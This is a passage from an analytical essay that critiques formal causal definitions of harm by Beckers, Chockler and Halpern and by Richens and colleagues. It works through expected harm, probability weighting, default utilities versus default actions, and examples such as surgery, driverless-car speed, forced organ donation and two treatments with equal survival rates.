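For the same reason, counting benefits does not change the car's choice. Bob's default is to be unhurt, so hitting the fence does not benefit him, even though it saves him from a much worse injury. Subtracting harm from benefit gives the harder fence a score of −0.6 and the collision −0.4, so the system still chooses the collision.

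## Harm when the outcome is uncertain

A doctor usually can't tell in advance how a patient will respond to a treatment, so a measure of harm that assumes a known context is of limited use for choosing a treatment. Beckers and colleagues therefore give each context a probability. They point out that we could apply any of decision theory's rules for acting under uncertainty to harm, including one that considers only the worst case. They begin with the most familiar rule, which is to take an average.

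### Surgery or medication

The expected harm of an action is

∑ Pr(*c*) × *QH*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all contexts *c*, and *QH*(*c*) is the action's quantitative harm in context *c*. As before, we treat each action in turn as the one taken.

In the first example, a doctor can prescribe medication or operate. Medication keeps the patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery either cures the patient completely, with a utility of 1, or kills the patient, with a utility of 0. The probability of death, *p*, depends on things like the patient's tolerance of anaesthesia. The simplest model has two contexts, one in which the patient would survive surgery and one in which the patient would die.

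| Option and default | Harm if the patient would survive surgery | Harm if the patient would die | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication, *d* = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5(1 − *p*) |
| Surgery, *d* = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5*p* |
| Medication, *d* = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgery, *d* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5*p* |

For *d* = 1, Beckers and colleagues give 0.5 for medication and *p* for surgery. These figures come from comparing every outcome with full health, even for a patient who would have died in surgery and so could not have reached full health either way. Their own definition allows a comparison only with what the alternative would have led to, which gives the lower figures in the table. For *d* = 0.5, they correctly give 0 and 0.5*p*, but their sentence mistakenly assigns both numbers to medication.

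The correction does not change the ranking. With *d* = 1, surgery does less harm on both sets of figures when *p* is below 0.5, and it also has the higher expected utility. With *d* = 0.5, medication does less harm however small *p* is.

If we hold no other facts fixed, the harm of an option with utility *u* is min(*d*, *b*) − min(*d*, *u*), where *d* is the default utility and *b* is the best utility available in that context. Only the second term differs between options, so minimising expected harm is the same as maximising expected utility with every utility capped at *d*. In the example, the cap changes nothing when the default is 1. When the default is 0.5, a complete cure counts for no more than being stable, so surgery adds risk without adding any benefit.

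Beckers and colleagues defend the lower default for a patient who has taken the medication for some time and is used to it. They conclude that one should not risk a bad outcome when an alternative is certain to be good enough. But many patients would surely accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for a complete cure, and with *d* = 0.5 the rule forbids it. The result is also very sensitive to the default. If *p* is 1%, surgery does less expected harm than the medication once the default exceeds about 0.505, so a patient who finds the medication very slightly unsatisfactory should have the operation.

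Beckers and colleagues cite some evidence that people's defaults move in this way. In experiments by Rigoli and colleagues, people chose differently between the same monetary gambles depending on whether the setting was low-value or high-value, although they knew the setting did not affect the probabilities. Rigoli and colleagues explain this by a change in the utility function. Beckers and colleagues reply that a change in the default would explain it equally well, and suggest looking for an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations.

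The ranking is less secure in a more detailed model. Suppose we add a variable *F*, which is 1 if the patient has a fatal reaction during surgery and 0 otherwise. A patient who would have had this reaction but received medication has *F* = 0. If we switch medication to surgery while holding *F* at 0, the patient is cured. With *d* = 1, medication therefore causes a harm of 0.5 in both contexts, which is also the figure that Beckers and colleagues give. But the expected harm of surgery is still 0.5*p*, because a patient who died in surgery would at best have been stable on medication.

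Surgery now does less expected harm than medication whenever *p* is below 1. If surgery kills 90% of patients, its expected harm is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for medication, so a doctor who minimised expected harm would operate. The same problem arose with the car and the safety fence, and strict harm solves it here too. A patient who would have died in surgery is better off with medication, so H3 fails and that context adds no strict harm. The expected strict harm of medication is then 0.5(1 − *p*), as in the simpler model.

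### Driving at the speed limit

Beckers and colleagues think expected harm sometimes gives an unreasonable answer even when it is easy to calculate. In their example, the manufacturer of a driverless car must decide whether its cars should drive at the speed limit or 80% of it. The probability of a fatal accident on a trip is 1 in 1,000,000 at the speed limit and 1 in 2,000,000 at the lower speed. Most people prefer the faster car, even after hearing these numbers.

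A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. The default utility is 1.

| Context | Probability | Harm of full speed | Harm of 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal accident at either speed | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fatal accident only at full speed | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000.9 | 0 |
| Fatal accident at either speed | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

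In the last row, the choice of speed makes no difference to the outcome, so it causes no harm. Multiplying each harm by its probability and adding the results gives an expected harm of about 0.5 for full speed and 0.1 for 80% speed. The slower speed therefore has the lower expected harm, although people prefer full speed. Changing the default to 0.9 does not help, as Beckers and colleagues note, and neither would any other default. Lowering the default can only reduce the credit we give for arriving early.

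Their solution is to replace each probability with a weight. A weighting function *w* takes a probability and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the weighted expected harm of an action is

∑ *w*(Pr(*c*)) × *QH*(*c*).

If *w*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected harm. For the drivers, Beckers and colleagues suppose that *w* is 0 for a chance of 1 in 2,000,000 and 1 for a chance of 999,999 in 1,000,000. The harm of full speed is then 0 and that of 80% speed is 0.1, so the order reverses. It would also reverse with any weight below about 1 in 10,000,000 for the smaller chance, which means treating the extra risk as less than a fifth of its real size.

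We could get the same ranking without weights by changing the utility of death. A delay lowers utility by 0.1, so the original utilities make death about ten million times as bad as arriving late. If the utility of death is −100,000 instead, the expected harm of full speed falls to about 0.05, and the faster car has the lower expected harm with the true probabilities. The preference for speed therefore shows that some of the original numbers don't match what drivers care about or believe, but those numbers need not be the probabilities.

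In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) observes that a higher speed limit brings convenience to many people and death to a few, and finds it reasonable to suppose that raising the limit is sometimes better overall. On that view, people who want the faster car may understand the risk correctly and accept it because getting there sooner is worth it.

### How people treat small chances

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge small probabilities in both directions. Beckers and colleagues quote Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1979 that people either neglect or overweight very unlikely events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans flew less and drove more, presumably because they overweighted the chance of another attack. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that this shift significantly increased deaths.

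Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, assume that people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. They use this to explain policies that expected harm cannot explain. Suppose one of 100 people has to suffer a harm. We can pick Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or hold a lottery among all 100. The expected harm is one unit under each policy, but picking Bob seems unfair, and the lottery makes everyone worry. The policy with the lowest sum of weighted probabilities divides the risk about equally between two people, possibly with a small chance for a third.

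They connect this with the American military draft. Men between 18 and 26 once spent years not knowing whether the army would call them up. The government later introduced priority groups by age, which concentrated the risk on some men and relieved others, although the army needed the same number of recruits.

Beckers and colleagues accept these examples but deny that people always overweight small chances. They cite research by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showing that people tend to underweight rare events when they learn about a risk from experience and overweight them when they read a description of it. Most drivers have made thousands of trips without a fatal accident, so they treat the risk as zero, though a recent death in the family might change that.

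This explanation fits everyday driving better than it fits the example. The people in the example keep their preference after being told the numbers, so they have both experience and a description. To say what *w* should be, we would need to know which of the two has more influence, and a manufacturer would need to know this for each group of customers.

### Splitting a risk into pieces

The formula has a more basic problem. It weights each context separately, and a context's probability depends on how many background variables the model has. If a harm of 1 occurs in a single context with a probability of 10%, the weighted harm is *w*(0.1). Adding 17 coin tosses that have nothing to do with the harm splits that context into 131,072 contexts, each with a probability of less than one in a million. If *w* is 0 for such small probabilities, the weighted harm is then 0.

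With 20 tosses, every context in the model is that unlikely, and even a certain death does no weighted harm.

A function that overweights small chances leads to the opposite absurdity. Let *w*(*p*) be the square root of *p*, which exaggerates every probability between 0 and 1. A 10% risk in a single context then has a weight of about 0.32. If we split that risk into 100,000 contexts, each with a probability of one in a million, each context has a weight of 0.001 and the weights add up to 100, although the worst possible harm is 1.

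Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem in the driving example by assuming, for simplicity, that there are only three contexts. But real trips differ in many ways, including weather, traffic and route. If a model included all these differences, no single context would have a probability of 999,999 in 1,000,000, so the harm of arriving late could drop out of the calculation along with the risk of dying.

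One remedy is to group all the contexts with the same amount of harm and weight their total probability, so that irrelevant coin tosses make no difference. Heidari and colleagues in effect do this, since they assume a single kind of harm and weight each person's overall chance of suffering it. But grouping fails when the amounts of harm differ even slightly. Wakker (1989) uses payments to explain why in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*.

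Suppose again that *w* is the square root. A 10% risk of a harm of 1 has a weighted harm of 0.316. If the harm is slightly smaller in half of these cases, there is a 5% risk of 1 and a 5% risk of 0.99. We can no longer group the cases because their harms differ, so the weighted harm is 0.224 × 1 + 0.224 × 0.99 ≈ 0.445. The weighted harm has gone up even though the situation has improved in some contexts and worsened in none. Economists call this a violation of stochastic dominance.

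Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, found a way to avoid it that economists now call rank-dependent utility. We put the outcomes in order and apply *w* to cumulative probabilities. For harm, we can list the amounts from the largest down, *h*₁ ≥ *h*₂ ≥ …, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The weight on *h*ᵢ is then

*w*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ᵢ) − *w*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ᵢ₋₁).

The first term is the weighted chance of a harm at least as bad as *h*ᵢ, and the second is the weighted chance of the harms listed before it. If *w*(0) = 0 and *w*(1) = 1, the weights add up to 1. If we split a 10% risk of a harm of 1 into any number of contexts, the terms in between cancel and the total weight is still *w*(0.1). In the example with harms of 1 and 0.99, the weights are 0.224 and 0.093. The total is 0.315, slightly below *w*(0.1) = 0.316 because one of the harms is slightly less than 1.

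Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, recalls developing the theory to correct a 1977 model by Jagdish Handa, which weighted each probability separately. Quiggin imagined someone whose wage could be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and who had the same chance of winning a job that paid $1 million a year. If weights depend only on probability, the $1 million job must get the same weight as a wage of exactly $20,439.72. It seems more reasonable to give the extreme outcome a different weight, and ranking the outcomes allows this.

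Kahneman and Tversky's original theory had the same flaw as Handa's, and they dealt with it by adding a stage in which people discard clearly inferior options. Their 1992 version used ranks instead. Surprisingly, Beckers and colleagues use the older form, even though they cite Quiggin's later work when they introduce weighting.

Adopting the rank-dependent formula would change little for Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. Each speed in the driving example does a positive amount of harm in only one context, so the formula gives the same result as theirs, and full speed is still the preferred choice. Rank dependence also fits the causal side of the definition, because it uses only the amount of harm in each context and the probabilities.

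### Should anyone use the weights?

Rank-dependent weights remove the inconsistency, but removing it doesn't settle whether a manufacturer or a government should use weights at all. Heidari and colleagues call their work purely interpretive. They want to explain existing policies, and they take no side on whether officials should act on mistaken perceptions of risk.

Beckers and colleagues want to choose actions by how much harm the actions do, so they write that a policy-maker has to balance how people judge risks against how they should judge them. But they suspect that underweighting from experience may partly reflect a legitimate preference. For example, we may accept higher risks from driving because we regard it as part of a normal life, whereas few people value living near a factory that produces poisonous gas.

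This is a plausible claim about what people value, but a poor reason to change the probabilities. If being able to drive to the pharmacy matters to people, we can include that in the utility of the trip, where others can see the number and dispute it. If we put it into *w* instead, we calculate as if the people who die on the road had been in no danger.

In the driverless car example, suppose a million cars each make two trips a day. Driving at full speed then causes about one extra death a day. On the example's utilities, this is a loss of about 1,000,000 units, compared with 200,000 for the time lost by driving slowly. But Beckers and colleagues calculate the weighted harm to each individual before adding the results together. The extra risk has a weight of 0 for every passenger, so the total is also 0, and the manufacturer can count the daily death as no harm.

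Ranking the outcomes of each trip would not change this. The problem also arises for individuals. Someone who makes two trips a day for 50 years runs an extra risk of about 1.8%, which few people would ignore if they faced it all at once. The weights therefore depend on whether we consider one trip or a lifetime of trips. Expected harm does not have this problem. Someone who thinks the slower car is the wrong choice would do better to reconsider the utilities.

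The case for overweighting small probabilities as a guide to decisions is no stronger. If the Americans who stopped flying in 2001 and drove instead had used the true probabilities, fewer of them would have died.

### Adding up harm to many people

The simplest way to measure what Beckers and colleagues call societal harm is to add up the harm to each person. This assumes that one person's unit of harm counts the same as another's, and it ignores who suffers. Suppose two policies each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. We would feel differently about a policy that harmed 1,000 poor African-Americans than about one that harmed 1,000 people chosen at random.

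To reflect this, Beckers and colleagues add a penalty. The modeller lists the groups that a policy should not single out. These can be as small as one person, and they need not be groups that discrimination law protects. One might be the residents of a mixed, middle-class neighbourhood harmed by a new freeway. If the average harm in some listed group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than an amount *β*, we add *α* to the total harm. With a large enough *α*, a policy that singles out a group always ranks below one that doesn't. If every available policy singles out some group, they all receive the same penalty, so their ranking depends only on the sums of harm.

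In the example, everyone has an expected harm of 0.01 if the victims are chosen at random, so no group's average differs from the population's. If the policy targets one group of 1,000, that group's average is 1, a difference of 0.99.

If *α* is large, the penalty can favor a policy that harms more people, because harming everyone else also reduces the difference. Let *β* be 0.5, and suppose the policy now does 0.6 units of harm to each of the other 99,000 people. The population average rises to 0.604, the difference falls below *β*, and the penalty disappears. Total harm rises from 1,000 to 60,400, but the change counts as an improvement if *α* is above 59,400. Beckers and colleagues describe the penalty as a sketch, and a better version would at least have to prevent this.

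### Headaches and deaths

Beckers and colleagues also use weighting and the group penalty on a puzzle about small harms to many people. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compares three situations:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people each have a moderate headache for a day.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Most people think one death is worse than any number of headaches. Norcross argues that they also think many people having headaches is worse than the same number each facing a small risk of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive to the pharmacy for headache tablets. He argues, too, that they think many people each facing a small risk of death is worse than one death, for instance when five million residents of a city are exposed to a poisonous gas. These three judgements form a cycle, which Norcross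 would break by giving up the first. He concludes that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

Beckers and colleagues reply that there is no cycle, because people judge the risks of the drive and the gas differently. They treat the chance of death from driving as almost zero because driving is familiar, but overweight the same chance from the gas because it is new and frightening.

Only the first half of this explanation is necessary. Five million one-in-a-million risks amount to five expected deaths, which is worse than one death even if people don't overweight the risk. Suppose a death does 1 unit of harm. The death is worse than five million headaches only if each headache does less than 1/5,000,000 of a unit. The headaches are then worse than the drives only if people treat a one-in-a-million risk as if it were smaller than one in five million. People who underweight the risk by that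 much can consistently hold all three judgements about five million people.

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that if we add harms, some number of headaches must do more harm than a death. They suggest treating the person who dies as a group of one, so that the penalty applies. For a fixed number of headaches, we can make *α* large enough that the death is worse, but for any finite *α*, some larger number of headaches does more harm than the death. *α* also can't be too large, or the single death becomes worse than exposing five million people to the gas.

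Norcross's earlier argument in *Comparing Harms* is harder to answer with a weighting function because it involves no probabilities to weight. A million people with broken legs seems worse than one death, and ten billion people with mild headaches seems worse than a million with broken legs. If "worse than" is transitive, ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death. We could block the conclusion by setting the default utility low enough that a mild headache is not a harm, but then giving one person a mild headache on purpose would be harmless too.

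### Forced organ donation

In the last of these examples, Billy is a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. The hospital could kidnap Billy and use his organs to save all five, which would be the better choice if only the number of lives mattered. Beckers and colleagues assume a default in which Billy and the patients all continue in their current state of health. They conclude that taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms no one.

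The second half of this claim follows from H1 and H2 only with an assumption about the default utility. The five patients die if the hospital leaves Billy alone and live if it takes his organs, so leaving him alone is a but-for cause of their deaths. They would have been better off alive, so H2 holds for all five. Leaving Billy alone therefore harms them unless H1 fails, which requires a default no higher than the utility of death.

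The patients are currently ill but alive, however. If death has a utility of 0, being ill but alive 0.3 and full health 1, then each patient who dies falls 0.3 below the default, which is their current state of health. The table assumes that a transplant would restore full health and that Billy's default is 1.

| Patients' default | Harm of taking Billy's organs | Harm of leaving the patients to die | Option with less harm |
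|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (death) | 1 | 0 | Leave Billy alone |
| 0.3 (ill but alive) | 1 | 1.5 | Take the organs |
| 1 (full health) | 1 | 5 | Take the organs |

To get their result, Beckers and colleagues have to read "continue in their current state" as letting the disease take its course. We could defend this reading on the ground that the patients have no claim to anyone else's organs. But it makes the absence of treatment the baseline, and in the same paper Beckers and colleagues object to Richens and colleagues' definition for doing that. It also implies that a nurse who smothered one of the patients would not have harmed him, which is the same drawback as setting Betty's default at drowning.

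The group penalty is not clearly a better way to protect Billy, even though taking his organs singles him out. Heidari and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their theory, because concentrating the harm on one person here reduces the number of deaths from five to one. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the protected groups could include every set of up to five people, which would make the five patients a protected group too.

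Suppose that everyone's default is full health and *β* is 0.5. If the population is just Billy and the patients, leaving Billy alone gives an average harm of 5/6. This is close to the patients' own average of 1, so there is no penalty. Taking his organs incurs a penalty, because Billy's harm is 1 and the average is 1/6. With *α* above 4, the hospital should therefore leave him alone. If the population also includes the other residents of a town of 1,000, whom neither choice affects, the average harm is close to 0 whatever the hospital does. Both choices then incur the penalty, so the hospital should take the organs.

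## The rival definition: comparison with a default action

Richens and colleagues replace the default level of well-being with a default action, such as giving no treatment. They measure harm by how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken that action. This is the counterfactual comparative account, except that the comparison need not be with a world in which the agent does nothing. They suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice.

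### The definition

Suppose an agent did *a* in observed circumstances *x*, and the outcome was *y*. Let *ā* be the default action, *Y*(*ā*) the outcome it would have produced, and *U* the person's utility, which may depend on the action as well as the outcome. The counterfactual harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = ∑ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)),

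where the sum runs over all outcomes *y′*. For each outcome that the default action might have produced, we work out how much better off the person would have been, count 0 if they would have been no better off, and multiply by the probability of that outcome. Because we cut off the gains before averaging, a chance that the default would have been worse does not offset a chance that it would have been better.

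The probability in the formula is conditional on what actually happened. Suppose a neighbour sprays someone's plants against mites. The default is not to spray, and the owner's utility is 1 if the plants live and 0 if they die.

| Context | Probability | If left alone | If sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mites, spray harmless | 60% | Live | Live |
| Mites, spray works | 20% | Die | Live |
| No mites, spray toxic | 5% | Live | Die |
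| Mites, spray fails | 15% | Die | Die |

Before anyone sprays, the plants have a 65% chance of surviving if left alone. If the neighbour sprays them and they die, that rules out the first two contexts and raises the probabilities of the other two from 5% and 15% to 25% and 75%. The plants would have lived only in the third context, so the harm is 0.25. Using the original 65% would overstate the harm, because plants that die after spraying probably had mites anyway.

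We find the expected harm before acting by averaging the harm over the possible outcomes. Sprayed plants die 20% of the time. The harm is 0.25 when a sprayed plant dies and 0 otherwise, so the expected harm of spraying is 0.05, which equals the probability of the third context.

### Benefit minus harm

The formula for benefit is the same as the one for harm, except that the last factor becomes max(0, *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) − *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*)). If the sprayed plants live, there is a 25% chance that they had mites and would otherwise have died, so the benefit is 0.25. Since 80% of sprayed plants live, the expected benefit is 0.2.

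Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. For the spray, the first difference is 0.2 − 0.05 and the second is 0.8 − 0.65, and both equal 0.15.

The proof is short. Take any pair of outcomes, one from the actual action and one from the default, and call their utilities *s* and *t*. Then

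max(0, *s* − *t*) − max(0, *t* − *s*) = *s* − *t*,

because at least one term on the left is always 0. Now average both sides over all pairs of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The left side becomes expected benefit minus expected harm. The right side becomes the average of *s* minus the average of *t*, which is the difference in expected utility.

The last step assumes that, once we know *x*, the agent's choice gives no further information about the background variables. If the neighbour sprayed only plants that looked ill, and *x* did not include how they looked, the sprayed plants would have had a worse-than-average chance without the spray.

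An action can therefore do more harm than another and still have the same expected utility, as long as it also does more good by the same amount. Someone who only maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm that comes with an equal benefit.

### The decision rule

To change this, Richens and colleagues choose the action with the highest value of

E[*U* | *a*, *x*] − *λ* E[*h* | *a*, *x*].

They call *λ* the agent's harm aversion. By the identity above, this is the same as maximising expected benefit minus (1 + *λ*) times expected harm. The expected benefit of spraying is four times its expected harm, so the neighbour should spray if *λ* is below 3. With *λ* = 0, the rule reduces to maximising expected utility.

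For any positive *λ*, the rule never selects an action if another action has less expected harm and at least as much expected utility. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective defined without counterfactuals will permit such needlessly harmful choices after some change in how actions affect outcomes.

The rule requires more information than a trial can give, since nobody can both spray the same plants and leave them alone. A trial would show survival rates of 80% and 65%, which are compatible with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the causal model is unknown. This avoids underestimating the harm but can lead to the worse choice. With *λ* = 1, spraying would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0.65 for leaving the plants alone, so the neighbour would not spray, although spraying is better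 given the true expected harm of 0.05.

Beckers and colleagues point out that a simpler form of the same rule appears in a debate about personalised medicine. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl's argument suggests treating a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + *λ* times the probability of harm. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual practice of treating whenever treatment raises the average chance of recovery, which amounts to setting *λ* = 0.

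Richens and colleagues illustrate the rule with an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment for Alice. Her return has a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, because the trade leaves Alice exposed to the market. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty. The trade cannot leave Alice worse off than the default, but a harm-averse assistant makes it only if *λ* is above about 12. Even with *λ* = 11, which looks high, the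 harm-averse assistant makes the reckless choice to multiply the investment by 20, because this raises the expected return by $1,900 and the expected harm is only about $158.

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil have a more basic objection, which Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) try to answer in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Suppose someone must play Russian roulette with either a default gun, which has a 1/6 chance of killing the player, or a second gun, which independently has a 1/7 chance. Switching to the second gun has a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died, and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of killing one who would have survived. Under the rule, with any *λ* above 0.2, the player should therefore keep the default gun, even though it is more likely to kill.

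Koch and colleagues reply that a decision with the same numbers can be sensible in another setting. A judge might release people before trial instead of imposing bail, even if bail would slightly reduce the number rearrested, because some people would be rearrested only as a result of the bail. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, as long as they concern what would have happened under every option and not only what did happen. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't give the roulette player a reason to choose the deadlier gun, because he wants to live and doesn't need to care which gun would have spared him. A positive *λ* makes sense only where it matters whether the agent caused the loss.

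### Harm along chosen routes

The definition so far has the same problem with preemption as the comparative account. In Richens and colleagues' example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Let *A* be 1 if Alice robs him, *E* be 1 if Eve robs him, and *B* be 1 if he still has his clubs, with each variable otherwise 0. Bob's utility equals *B*. The equations are *E* = 1 − *A*, and *B* = 1 if *A* and *E* are both 0. The default is that Alice does not rob him.

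To deal with such cases, Richens and colleagues define path-specific harm. We choose which arrows in the causal model to include and then switch to the default action. Each variable responds to the switch only through the included arrows, while the other arrows keep carrying their actual values. Here we leave out the arrow from Alice's choice to Eve's.

| | *A* | *E* | *B* | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
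| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Default action, all routes included | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Default action, route through Eve kept as it was | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total harm is 0, because Bob would have lost his clubs anyway. The direct harm is 1, because if we hold fixed that Eve did not rob him, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice left him alone. Halpern's test for causation also allows us to hold the variable *E* fixed, so with a default utility of 1, the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition gives a harm of 1 as well.

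Halpern's test lets us hold fixed any variables that reveal a dependence, while Richens and colleagues want the modeller to choose the causal paths that suit the question. They defend this with two stories that have the same causal model. In the first, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1, which prevents Eve from stealing both. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who has no other way to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In each story Bob's utility is 1, but it would have been 0 if Alice had done nothing and 2 if both women had left him alone.

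In both stories the total harm is 0 and the direct harm is 1. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to stop Eve. This gives the intuitive verdicts, but the model doesn't represent Alice's reason, so the modeller has to judge her motives before choosing which routes to count.

### Who chooses the inputs?

Beckers and colleagues object to this freedom. Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an agent's action caused harm, and how much, but their definition can be applied only after someone has supplied a default action and perhaps a set of routes. Beckers and colleagues argue that a default has little point if any action can serve as one, and that the modeller can also tailor the result by choosing the routes.

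Richens and colleagues reply that the same is true of treatment effects. We cannot say how effective a drug is without comparing it with something, such as a placebo or another drug, and the definition of a treatment effect does not determine which. They think the question "Was this harmful?" is similarly incomplete, although the setting often makes the comparison obvious. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is that she keeps her golf clubs, so the harm of keeping them is 0. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so the harm of keeping them is 1.

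Some applications have an obvious default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns systems that help a human expert by offering a set of possible answers. The default is that the expert decides alone, so the system can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also takes a baseline decision as given, to estimate how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause.

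The analogy with treatment effects fails when we use harm to choose between actions, because changing the default action can reverse their order. Changing the baseline of a treatment effect adds the same amount to every treatment's effect, so the order stays the same. Suppose the neighbour with the mite spray has *λ* = 4.

| Default action | Score for spraying | Score for leaving the plants alone | Choice |
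|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plants alone | 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.6 | 0.65 | Leave them alone |
| Spray the plants | 0.8 | 0.65 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.15 | Spray |

The default action ranks first in both rows, because an action never does harm compared with itself. Richens and colleagues rightly say that this is trivial and does not mean the default action is morally preferable. But their rule penalises every other action for the harm it does relative to the default, so whoever chooses the default can decide what the neighbour does.

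A default that changes over time can cause other problems. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a hypothetical clinic with three options for latent tuberculosis. At least half of the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. If the clinic compares each new option with its current practice, and switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose, it ends up prescribing weak antibiotics, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

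This happens because Sawant and Stensrud count how many patients are worse off, not by how much. Richens and colleagues' rule can't return the clinic to a practice it has abandoned, even if the default changes after every switch. The current practice does no harm compared with itself, so the rule replaces it only with one that has a higher expected utility. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, which rules out a return to an earlier practice. The clinic may instead get stuck with the practice it started with, like the neighbour with the spray.

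### Is a default utility less arbitrary?

Richens and colleagues point out that a default utility is an input too. Beckers and colleagues leave the question of what determines it to future empirical and philosophical work, so they can hardly demand a rule for default actions.

In a single known context, if we hold no other facts fixed, choosing a default utility gives the modeller much the same freedom as choosing a default action. Beckers and colleagues note that we could set the default utility to the utility of the default action. Their formula then gives the same amount of harm as the rival one. So on either definition, a modeller can choose a default that hides harm, but can't use the default to show harm where there is none.

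A default utility is in some ways less constrained than a default action, since it can be any number, including one that no available action would reach. This is useful when the customary tip is $20 and Alice has only $5, because the default can still be the utility of a $20 tip. A default action has to be something she could do, such as tipping $20 or whatever she has, if that is less. The default utility can also vary with the context, so a modeller could choose a separate number for each one, whereas a single default action determines the comparison in every context.

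The objection about routes is stronger. Under the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition, the modeller can influence which facts we hold fixed only by choosing the variables. Richens and colleagues let the modeller choose the routes as well.

A modeller using Beckers and colleagues' definition could still distinguish the thief from the mercy killer. With a default utility of 2, both stories involve harm, though not strict harm. If we lower the default to 1 for the man facing torture, reasoning that a painless death was the best he could expect, shooting him is no longer a harm. But then nobody who killed him painlessly in that context would have harmed him, whatever their reason.

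## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues introduce their definition with a choice between two treatments, and Beckers and colleagues apply their own definition to the same example. The disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but according to *Counterfactual harm* doctors systematically favour treatment 1. The paper cites no evidence for this, though it is plausible. Both groups explain the preference by saying that treatment 1 does less harm, but they disagree about how much harm each treatment does.

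### Six kinds of patient

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues describe each patient by three independent background factors:

- Half of the patients are robust, which means that they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, so it has no effect on them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and it kills them.

Patients recover with treatment 1 if they are either robust or not resistant, and with treatment 2 if they are not allergic. Resistance doesn't affect whether robust patients survive, so we need only six groups of patients. We multiply proportions to find the size of each group. For example, the last group is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% of patients.

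| Kind of patient | Share | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10% | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24% | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6% | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16% | Dies | Dies | Lives |
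| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4% | Dies | Dies | Dies |

Living has a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0, so the expected utility of an option is its survival rate.

### Harm compared with no treatment

If the default action is to give no treatment, the expected counterfactual harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies with it but would have lived without it. This is true of no patients under treatment 1, so its expected harm is 0. It is true of the robust, allergic patients under treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.10. Giving no treatment also has an expected harm of 0, because we are comparing it with itself.

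Treatment 2 also does more good, saving 40% of patients from the disease compared with 30% for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.30 for both, which matches the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Anyone with a harm aversion *λ* above 0 will choose treatment 1.

### Harm compared with a cure

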